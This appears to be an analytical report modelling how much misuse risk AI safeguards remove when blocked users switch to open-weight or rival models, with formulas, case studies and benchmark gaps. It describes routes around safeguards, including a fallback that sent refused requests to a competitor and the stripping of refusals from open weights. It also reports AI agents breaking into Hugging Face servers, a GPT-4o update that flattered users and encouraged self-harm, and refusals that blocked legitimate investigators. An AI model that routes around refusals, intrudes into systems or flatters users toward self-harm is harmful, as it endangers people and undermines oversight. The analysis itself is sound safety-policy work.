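# How much risk an AI safeguard removes when blocked misusers can switch to other models or methods

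## What happens to the risk when a blocked misuser can go elsewhere?

A safeguard is any measure that stops or hinders misuse of an AI model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, ban some of them, and limit the riskiest capabilities to approved customers. Nearly all of these measures cover only one model or one company's models, so a person they stop can still try another company's. The risk that a safeguard removes therefore depends partly on which other models exist, how good they are, and what people do after they are blocked, which its developer does not control.

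A misuser is a person or group that seeks a model's help to do serious harm. When a leading commercial chatbot refuses to help a misuser with part of a plan, four things can happen.

A blocked misuser may download an open-weight model, one whose weights (the trained numbers that determine what it produces) anyone can copy and run. He may switch to another company's hosted model, which runs on that company's machines and refuses less. He may do without AI and use search engines, textbooks or people who know the subject. Or he may give up, because he was never very serious, the refusal worried him, or the next route looked like too much work.

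A fifth possibility is that the blocked misuser tries again on the same model with a reworded request or a new account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from over 30 countries, found that attackers still get past safeguards at a relatively high rate, though the rate has been falling. Retries concern the strength of the safeguard rather than substitution, so we can set them aside by counting people as blocked only if they never get through.

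Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which blocking a request did not stop the work. In May 2026, the company, which makes the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on how a virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and the research continued. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so "misuser" may be the wrong word for them.

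Anthropic learned about the fallback because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code for it. Someone who switches to a different model after a refusal leaves no such record, so the company that refused him will usually never learn which of the four outcomes followed.

### What a developer can enforce

A closed model is one that people can use only through a service that its developer or a partner controls, so every request passes through that service's machines. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots, to services that let customers send requests from their own software or even adapt the model to their needs.

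That lets the developer use several safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists filters around the model, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of the terms of use. The developer can also repair a model after release or withdraw it. After outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version.

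Developers lose most of this control when they release a model's weights. They can publish filters alongside the model, but users can choose not to run them. There are no accounts to ban, and developers can't recall copies. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way. Copies of a model keep the refusals trained into its weights, but further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at best make harmful retraining onerous enough to deter people. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

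He was talking about safeguards on open-weight models. It is less clear whether those models also make safeguards on closed models pointless, because free weights can still be expensive to use. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They infer that the misuse risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A lone misuser might have to use a smaller model.

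A complication acknowledged in the same framework is that only one person needs the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because that person can share the result. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such modified text models already exist. People who use a shared copy still need hardware and the judgement to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hosting sites can make modified models somewhat harder to get by taking them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere.

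### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Whether blocking a misuser reduces harm depends on how much the model would have helped them. This help is usually called uplift, which is the improvement in a misuser's chance of success that a model gives over a stated alternative. Uplift depends on which alternative is chosen. The same new model may give the same novice a lot of uplift over a search engine and almost none over an open-weight model released six months earlier.

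People do not always define the alternative to using a model in the same way. In its work on cyberattacks, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Neither comparison shows what a blocked misuser loses by switching to another AI model.

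Marginal risk applies the same idea to society. Risk itself combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The marginal risk of a model is what it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose, while absolute risk is the total. The two can come apart over time. Bengio and colleagues warn that a run of releases, each of which adds an acceptably small amount, can leave the total much higher than anyone would have accepted in one step. (Which baseline to subtract is a dispute of its own.)

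The natural measure of how much risk a safeguard removes is the absolute risk without it minus the absolute risk with it, assuming open-weight models, laxer services and textbooks are available in both cases.

### Blocking an attempt is not preventing a harm

Developers can count the requests they refuse. It is tempting to read that count as a measure of safety, and this is where substitution does its damage. Suppose that 100 equally dangerous misusers try a model, that the safeguard blocks 90 of them, and that 60 of the 90 move to an alternative which gives them half the chance of success, while the other 30 give up:

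90 − (60 × ½) = 60

Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 per cent of misuse attempts but prevents only 60 per cent of the harm, because a third of the harm it blocked happens by another route. This share is the displacement ratio. Any such gap between attempts blocked and harm prevented closes only if no blocked misusers switch or if the alternatives are useless to them.

The example treats all 100 people as equally dangerous, which probably overstates the safeguard's effect. The 60 who switch are likely to be the most capable, and if they are, more than a third of the harm comes back.

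A block count is also flawed because it includes people who were never going to harm anyone. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the Hugging Face investigators' analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, the investigators used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead. Those refusals prevented no harm. The episode shows that blocked users switch when they have a reason to, and that the substitute can be good enough for demanding work. It is unclear how far this applies to misusers, because Hugging Face already had open models and people who knew how to run them, which made switching unusually easy.

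### Two extreme views

One position, which this report calls the no-effect view, is that a safeguard is pointless once any comparable unguarded model exists. This view has some merit. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone else, and the most worrying misusers are presumably the least likely to stop at a refusal. If a determined group can get the same help elsewhere within a few hours, the refusal delays the group only by those hours.

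The safeguard is pointless, though, only if everyone it blocks switches and the alternative serves them as well as the guarded model would have. The first assumption is doubtful for casual misusers. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated users remain a concern. The second assumption doesn't follow from calling the models "comparable", because two models can score similarly on a general test and still differ greatly on the one task a misuser needs.

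In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. The safeguard therefore seems to have reduced the help the researcher got, even though the researcher switched models. The estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic was judging its own product. We can also learn little from this case about how much a strong model from elsewhere would have helped, because the researcher switched to weaker models from the same company.

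The opposite position, the full-credit view, counts every blocked attempt as harm prevented. People can adopt it without arguing for it when they quote a block rate as if it were a fall in risk. This view also has some merit, because some people do give up, and the developer has good data on blocks and almost none on what follows them. A block can also have benefits beyond stopping one request. In the virus case, the filter prompted Anthropic to investigate, and the investigation ended with warnings to other AI companies and to governments. A calculation based only on whether the misuser found another model would omit that benefit.

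The full-credit view is correct only if nobody switches, or if the alternatives are useless to those who do. It also requires that every blocked attempt would otherwise have ended in harm, and the case of the Hugging Face investigators is enough to disprove that.

Each view could be roughly right about some misusers. A state laboratory with its own computing staff may lose almost nothing when one model refuses, if other models can give the same help. Someone who asks in a moment of anger may never ask again after one refusal. A safeguard's effect on risk therefore depends on the mix of misusers it blocks, and especially on which kind accounts for more of the expected harm.

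### What the answer depends on

Three quantities decide where between the extremes a given safeguard falls.

One factor is how many blocked misusers switch at all. This is mostly a question about behaviour, and the cases above are anecdotes, which show that switching happens but not how often.

The remaining risk also depends on how well the alternative serves those who switch, on their particular task. The trend is unfavourable to safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones as having narrowed considerably, and Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent tests as of February 2026. A gap of that size still matters, however, and general tests are an imperfect guide to what a misuser can do with a model.

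The last is how long it takes a misuser to get the alternative working. The platform developer in Anthropic's virus case took days to get back in, and already had a route to a competitor's model. Someone who has to find hardware, learn to run a large model and work out whether its answers are any good will need longer, and may have to wait for a good enough open-weight model to be released. Even if the misuser eventually gets the alternative working, the delay gives defenders time to fix the weakness he meant to exploit and gives the authorities more chances to notice him.

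The three are not independent. Making the alternatives worse or slower leads more misusers to give up and reduces the harm that each one who switches can do.

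## How is substitution written into a risk model?

A short formula combines how many blocked misusers switch with how well the alternative works for them. The formula describes a single moment, so it omits how long switching takes, which needs a separate model.

### The formula for the displacement ratio

A misuser who relies on an AI model without safeguards succeeds with probability p_F, where F stands for "frontier", the usual word for the most capable models. The developer then adds a safeguard that stops a share b of all attempts. Of the misusers it stops, a share s_k switches to route k, where each succeeds with probability p_k. A route can be an open-weight model, a rival company's service, or books and search engines. The shares s_k can add up to less than one because some misusers may give up.

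Before the safeguard, an attempt succeeds with probability p_F. Afterwards, the attempts that get through, a share 1 − b, succeed as often as before, and the blocked misusers succeed as often as their new routes allow. Together that makes

(1 − b) p_F + b Σ s_k p_k

where Σ means that we add up the products for all the routes. Subtracting this from p_F gives the fall in risk, and dividing by p_F turns the fall into a share of the original risk:

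share of risk removed = b (1 − D), with D = Σ s_k p_k / p_F

The safeguard reduces risk by the whole block rate if the displacement ratio, D, is 0 (the full-credit view), and not at all if D is 1 (the no-effect view).

In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, and a misuser with the unguarded model has a 10% chance of success.

| What the blocked misuser does | Share of blocked misusers | Chance of success | Contribution to D |
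| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to an open-weight model | 50% | 4% | 0.20 |
| Moves to a rival provider | 10% | 6% | 0.06 |
| Carries on without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Gives up | 20% | none | 0 |

D is 0.28, so the risk falls by 0.9 × 0.72, or about 65%, not 90%. Without the safeguard, 100 out of 1,000 attempts would have succeeded. With it, 100 attempts get through and produce 10 successes, and the 900 blocked misusers produce another 25 by other routes, for a total of about 35.

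Now suppose someone releases a better open-weight model, raising the chance of success with open-weight models from 4% to 9%. D increases to 0.53, and the safeguard removes only 42% of the risk. It still blocks the same requests, so the developer's own statistics would not change.

The formula also implies that even a perfect safeguard removes only 1 − D of the risk, which is 72% with the weaker open-weight model and 47% with the better one. With the weaker model, raising the block rate from 90% to 99% removes about 6 more percentage points of risk, while halving D instead would remove nearly 13 more. But the developer controls the block rate b and has little influence over D.

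D can in principle exceed 1 if misusers chose the guarded model for convenience and the block pushes them to a better option. This is probably rare, since most people who knew of one would already have taken it.

### What the formula takes for granted

One assumption is that every success does the same damage, but a misuser with a weaker model might succeed only against smaller targets. Multiplying each chance of success by the average damage per success on that route, before adding the results, accounts for this. If successes with the open-weight model did half as much damage as the others, D in the original example would drop from 0.28 to 0.18 and the safeguard would remove 74% of the risk.

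Another assumption is that every misuser in the calculation would have used this model if it had no safeguard. Some never would have, because they already prefer an open-weight model or distrust a service that keeps records, so the safeguard doesn't reduce the risk from them. If only 40% of the total risk from some kind of attack runs through the guarded model, a 65% cut in that part lowers the total by 26%. A developer that quotes the 65% is reporting only the reduction in risk through its own model.

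The formula also treats the block rate and the alternatives as independent, but they may not be. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes them harder to find directly. A better open-weight model could therefore lower b as well as raise D.

### Why averages mislead

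So far every misuser has had the same chance of success and the same tendency to switch. Real misusers differ in both, and those more likely to succeed are probably also more likely to switch, since the skills needed to run an alternative model also help in doing harm with it. The invented population below keeps the overall 10% chance of success with the unguarded model and has only one alternative.

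| | Casual misusers | Skilled misusers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all attempts | 80% | 20% | |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Share that moves to an open-weight model when blocked | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the open-weight model | 1% | 16% | 4% |

Someone who puts the averages into the formula gets D = 0.5 × 4 / 10 = 0.20. That is wrong. Calculated separately, D is 0.08 for the casual group and 0.48 for the skilled one. The skilled make a fifth of the attempts but would have caused 60% of the harm, and the overall D is the average weighted by harm, not by headcount:

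0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.32

With a 90% block rate, the safeguard removes 61% of the risk, compared with the 72% estimated from averages. Skilled misusers account for nine tenths of the harm that blocked misusers still cause by switching to other models or methods.

The safeguard removes even less risk if skilled misusers are also better at evading it. Suppose it blocks 95% of casual attempts but only 70% of skilled ones. The developer's headline block rate is still 90%, but the fall in risk is now 57%.

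The average of a product is the product of the averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance. A simple fix is to define p_k as the success rate of the people who actually take route k, which in this population is 6.4%, not 4%. The formula then gives the right answer if the block rate is the same for everybody. This success rate is hard to measure, because a trial in which ordinary volunteers try out an open-weight model would produce something like 4%.

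The averages could also make D too high, if the people most eager to switch had no chance of success by any route. For harms that take real expertise, this seems the less likely of the two errors.

### Elasticity, and the separate decision to quit

Some safeguards, such as identity checks, usage limits and the threat of a ban, make a closed model more expensive, slower or riskier to misuse without stopping people outright. A misuser may respond by shifting some of the work to other models or methods.

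Economists describe such shifts with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two routes for each one per cent change in their relative cost. If the elasticity is zero, the ratio does not respond to cost. When it is very high, nearly everyone moves to whichever route has become slightly cheaper. If the elasticity σ is the same at all relative costs, multiplying the closed model's cost relative to the open-weight model's by k multiplies the ratio of open-weight to closed use by k^σ.

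Suppose that misusers use open-weight and closed models in a ratio of 1 to 4, so that open-weight models account for 20% of misuse. New safeguards then triple the relative cost of misusing closed models. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the ratio also triples, to 3 to 4, and the open-weight share rises to 43%. With an elasticity of 3, the ratio grows by a factor of 3³ = 27, to 27 to 4, and the open-weight share rises to 87%.

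The elasticity describes how the remaining misuse divides between the two routes, not how much misuse people give up. Suppose there are 100 attempts, 20 using open-weight models and 80 using the closed one, and the elasticity is 1. If the cost of using the closed model triples and nobody gives up, the split becomes 43 open-weight and 57 closed. If people give up 30 of the attempts, it becomes 30 and 40. The open-weight share is 43% in both cases, so an analyst could not tell them apart from the shares alone, but open-weight misuse grows by 23 attempts in the first case and only 10 in the second.

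The two numbers are useful for different safeguards. The elasticity matters a good deal for a safeguard that only makes the closed model harder or more expensive to misuse, since many people will keep using that model. It hardly matters for a refusal that nobody can get around, because what matters then is whether people carry on at all, and everyone who does must go elsewhere.

A constant elasticity is a doubtful assumption. While open-weight models are too weak for a task, few serious misusers will switch to them, even if the closed model becomes much harder to misuse. Once an open-weight model can do the task, a small increase in that difficulty might make most of these misusers switch. An elasticity estimated before that point would be badly wrong after it.

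### The logit model and its flaw

With more than two routes, economists often turn to the logit model of choice. It gives each route k a score V_k that stands for its attractiveness, taking quality, cost, familiarity and risk together. The probability that a person chooses route k is

e^(V_k) / Σ e^(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the routes on offer, including k itself. Higher scores mean higher probabilities, but the less attractive routes keep some users, which makes room for differences in taste and knowledge that the analyst can't see. The elasticity of the last few paragraphs is a special case: if the score falls in proportion to the logarithm of cost, the logit model reproduces the same arithmetic, with σ as the weight that people put on cost.

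The model is convenient because an analyst only needs to know how people divide among the routes today to calculate where they would go if one route closed. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of any two routes depends only on the scores of those two. Closing a third route therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, and displaced users spread over the remaining routes in proportion to those routes' existing shares.

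The logit model can be badly wrong when some of the routes resemble each other. Suppose that 60% of misusers rely on one closed model, 10% on a rival's closed model, 10% on an open-weight model and 20% on search engines and books. If the first model becomes unusable, the logit model predicts that half of its users will switch to search engines and books, a quarter to the rival's model and a quarter to the open-weight model, because it divides them in proportion to the remaining routes' existing shares. But these users had chosen a chatbot, so most of them would presumably look for another one.

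The mistake also affects D. With the chances of success from the original example (6% at the rival, 4% with the open-weight model, 1% without AI and 10% with the closed model), the logit split gives a D of 0.30. If 80% of the displaced users instead went to the two AI routes in equal numbers, D would be 0.42. A logit model that ignores the resemblance between AI models therefore tends to overstate how much risk the safeguard removes.

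Economists' standard remedy is the nested logit, which groups similar routes and assumes that displaced users turn first to other routes in their own group. It requires an additional number for each group that measures how alike its routes are, and for misuse somebody would have to guess that number. To include quitting as a "do nothing" route, the analyst also needs to know its share before the block, but nobody counts the people who considered an attack and dropped the idea.

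### Adding time

Even a blocked misuser who is certain to switch may have to wait. Commey (2026) models this wait in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which is about whether a developer should release or withhold a model's weights. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that keeps a misuser from getting dangerous help, though the paper does not discuss that case in detail.

Commey treats the time until someone can use an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ. A person who is still waiting therefore has the same chance of getting a substitute in any short period of a given length, however long they have already waited. The average wait is 1/λ, and the share of people still without a substitute after time t is e^(−λt). Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, so a model may be adequate for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own.

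In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a substitution rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait a little over a year on average. After one year 39% of them are still waiting, and after two years 15%. If the rate is 3 a year, the average wait is four months, but 63% have their substitute sooner than that, and only 5% are still waiting after a year.

A misuser can have several channels to a substitute model at once. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, copying a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign or competing developers. If the channels are independent, the rates at which they provide access add up. Hypothetically, new releases might contribute 0.50 a year, intermediaries 0.30 and theft 0.15, for a total of 0.95. If the authorities shut down the intermediaries, the total falls to 0.65 and the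 average wait for access rises from about 1.05 years to 1.5. Closing one channel helps less than its news coverage might suggest, because the others stay open.

We can add waiting time to the static example, in which half of the blocked misusers move to an open-weight model. We assume they find a usable one at a rate of 0.95 a year and act as soon as they have it, while everyone else acts at once. At the start, D is 0.08 and the safeguard removes 83% of the risk. After a year, D has risen to 0.20 and the reduction has fallen to 72%. The reduction then approaches the 65% given by the static formula. A safeguard's effect on risk therefore changes over time, and the static formula gives its long-run value.

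What makes the delay valuable is mostly what defenders do with it. Commey considers a policy in which chosen defenders get a model first and the public gets it after a fixed time τ. The defenders complete their protection at a rate μ. They gain a real head start only if they finish before the adversary has a substitute and before the public release. The chance that they finish around time t while the adversary is still waiting is μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt), and adding this up from the start to τ gives

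μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so protection takes 0.4 years on average, or nearly five months. With a one-year window, the defenders come first about 70% of the time if λ is 0.95 and about 45% of the time if λ is 3.

Extending the window adds little to the defenders' chances, which would be 72% and 45% if it never closed. One side or the other has nearly always finished within a year, so the outcome depends mainly on their relative speed. In the faster case, doubling the defenders' speed would raise their chance from 45% to 62%. Commey gives a bleaker example in which slow defenders (μ = 0.5) facing quick adversaries (λ = 4) have an 11% chance in a one-year window.

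Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. It starts the clock at zero for everybody and treats each person's chance of finding a substitute as independent, whereas a strong open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such common shocks. If they dominate, e^(−λt) is better read as the probability that nobody has a substitute yet than as the share of people without one. The expected harm may be the same, but the safeguard then holds almost completely until the release and afterwards fails for most switchers at once, so defenders who plan for a gradual decline would be unprepared.

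The other is the meaning of "available". Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, but its guidance recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Commey uses the case to show that a downloadable model can be far from usable. An extended version of the risk model therefore adds a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use. Measured gaps between open-weight and closed models compare release dates, so they do not include that delay.

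### Who is delayed, and whether that is worth it

Restrictions delay defenders too. Commey shows that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. When commercial models refused the Hugging Face investigators' requests, the investigators had an open-weight model to fall back on, but a small hospital's security staff may not.

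Commey uses this to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. In a simplified version, there can be a threshold for how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Above it, releasing the weights does more good than controlling them, because control no longer delays the people it was aimed at. But if release would enable enough casual misuse or irreversible damage, there is no threshold, and control is better however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Safeguards that an expert can strip from an open-weight model may still be worth having, since they can deter casual misusers.

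These results show which quantities matter but can't settle which policy is best. Commey describes the parameter values as illustrative assumptions. With the baseline values, the early-access policy ranks first with a window of 1.72 years, but that length is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed, and Commey says not to read it as a recommendation. Controlled access ranked first in 18% of 2,048 tested combinations of thirteen inputs. That share fell to 8% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32% with wider ones. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

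The paper lists six things that nobody has measured. The first is λ, the time sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute through any channel.

### How published risk models treat switching

Two prominent, detailed risk models of AI misuse have no term for blocked misusers switching to other models or methods.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), produced at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The models follow a six-step procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk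 Modeling* (2025). That paper starts from the criticism that AI companies' safety frameworks attach safeguards to levels of capability without measuring the risk itself, so nobody can say how much risk the safeguards remove.

The team first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor, assuming attackers get negligible help from AI. It then estimated how the factors change when attackers have an AI system that can solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the second set of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model to play five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss.

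Before any of these numbers enter the model, Murray and colleagues make an assumption that is important for substitution. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. In the terms used above, either b is 0, or b is positive and D is 1. The models estimate how much risk AI adds, but not how much of it a safeguard removes.

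The paper suggests fixing this by multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the relevant capabilities. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because even the most advanced models remained open to manipulation, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve. How well the factor would account for substitution depends on what "access" means. If it means access to one particular model, the factor is 1 − b, and a perfect safeguard would seem to eliminate the risk. If it means access to the capability from any source, the factor covers switching to an equally good model but not to a somewhat worse one.

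The models by Murray and colleagues already have a better place to include switching. Their estimates depend on the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's AI can solve, and this input can be a spread of values instead of a single one. Murray and colleagues mention that the spread could represent attackers who use several AI systems of different ability. A safeguard on the best model would then shift some attackers towards the scores of the open-weight models, and those who quit would be subtracted from the number of attackers. The calculation would then give a new expected loss. The shares s_k are the only addition it would need.

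Such an exercise would also test the assumption of equal damage. Murray and colleagues found that, depending on the scenario, AI increased risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, by raising their chance of success or by increasing the damage. If that is right, a formula based only on chances of success will leave out part of what a misuser loses by moving to a weaker model, and so will overstate D.

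The numbers are not ready for such use. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact values. D may be less affected than the totals because it is a ratio, so an error that inflates p_k and p_F by the same factor cancels out.

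*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly because it is about safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

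Clymer and colleagues' model measures a misuser's effort in time. Experts first estimate how much time novices are willing to spend, and how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, both without an AI assistant and with an unguarded one. Paid testers then try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. Account bans count as additional time. Safeguards lower the risk in this model by slowing novices down, so that more of them give up before they succeed. The paper defines the assistant's uplift as the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

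In this risk model, other AI models appear only as tools that testers may use to get past the safeguards. Novices never give up on the guarded assistant and go elsewhere. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long each one takes. Taken literally, the model implies that strong enough safeguards would waste so much of novices' time that they would do worse than if the assistant had never existed. Real novices would at some point switch to a textbook or another chatbot.

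Ignoring substitutes overstates both the risk that the guarded assistant adds and the share of risk that the safeguard removes. The first error is on the cautious side for Clymer and colleagues, who want to show that the guarded assistant adds less than some acceptable amount of risk. Suppose in the invented example that blocked misusers can only fall back on working without AI, so each has a 1% chance of success. Per 1,000 attempts, the guarded assistant then appears to add 9 successes to what would have happened without it. With the full set of alternatives it adds about 7, because some of the people it helps would have succeeded elsewhere. The second error makes the safeguard look better than it is. Under the same assumption, D is 0.10 and the safeguard appears to remove 81% of the risk, compared with 65% in the full calculation.

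Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely. Novices who are partway through an attempt speed up, and in the example run the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level. That leaves enough time for a developer who has promised to react within one month. A strong open-weight release could be added to the simulation as the same kind of shock. The outcome would be worse, because the developer's last resort in the paper is to restrict access to its own assistant, which would do nothing about the released model.

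None of these works estimates an elasticity of substitution for AI misuse. Commey's rates are assumptions, and the other two papers give misusers no second route. Companies would find it hard to estimate an elasticity from the data they hold, because the calculation needs the ratio between two kinds of use before and after a change in cost, and a developer's records cover only one of them.

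## How far behind are the AI models that misusers could switch to?

Researchers can't observe p_k, a blocked misuser's chance of success by another route, without watching real attacks, so they test the models instead. They usually report how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. This gap limits substitution because misusers can't switch to a model that doesn't exist yet. Converting the gap into an estimate of p_k takes some care.

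### Why a gap in months is not a gap in success

If closed models reach the ability a task requires in month 0 and open-weight models reach it in month 5, a misuser blocked by the closed models' safeguards has no equally capable AI model to switch to for five months. After that, he can switch to an open-weight model, so the safeguards provide much less protection. If a developer needs the first four months to build its safeguard, the safeguard has its full effect for only one month.

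By month 5, closed models can do harder tasks, and misusers have only begun waiting for open-weight models that can do them too. At any time, a safeguard matters most for the tasks that closed models can do and open-weight models can't. The number of these tasks depends on the lag and on how fast closed models improve.

In late 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. With a doubling time of eight months, an open-weight model that is eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can. UK AISI has since reported faster doubling, which can widen the gap in ability even if the lag in months shrinks. For example, if the doubling time fell to four months, a model five and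 a half months behind would manage tasks less than 40% as long as the best closed model could.

Even a fixed gap in ability has very different effects on different tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model completes the task with probability

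1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI plots ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table shows the effect a 400-point gap would have on three invented tasks.

| Task | Closed model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Ratio p_k / p_F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 99% | 91% | 0.92 |
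| Medium | 50% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Hard | 10% | 1% | 0.11 |

Suppose a safeguard on the closed model blocks every misuser, and they all switch to the weaker model. The safeguard then removes 8% of the risk from the easy task, 82% from the medium one and 89% from the hard one, even though the lag in months is the same for all three. These figures are based on the models' chances of success on a test. A misuser's chances also depend on what they can do when the model gets stuck and whether anyone stops them.

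### Four to seven months in cyberattacks

The most detailed public measurement of the gap is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

UK AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding weaknesses in websites or working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

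GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's internal tests.

The second test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

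On long attacks, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at cyber tasks. It was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on these attacks, a larger gap than UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't carry out a long plan. Tests by the AI security company Irregular suggest that planning is the larger problem. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that on self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 showed technical depth similar to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but was less reliable. It completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, on which the three closed models did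 better.

Errors at each step compound over a long attack, so two models that perform almost equally on single tasks can differ widely in how often they complete the attack. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack in 19% of runs. At 90% per step, it does so in 3% of runs, about a sixth as often.

Open-weight models are cheaper. At the developers' advertised rates, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. UK AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

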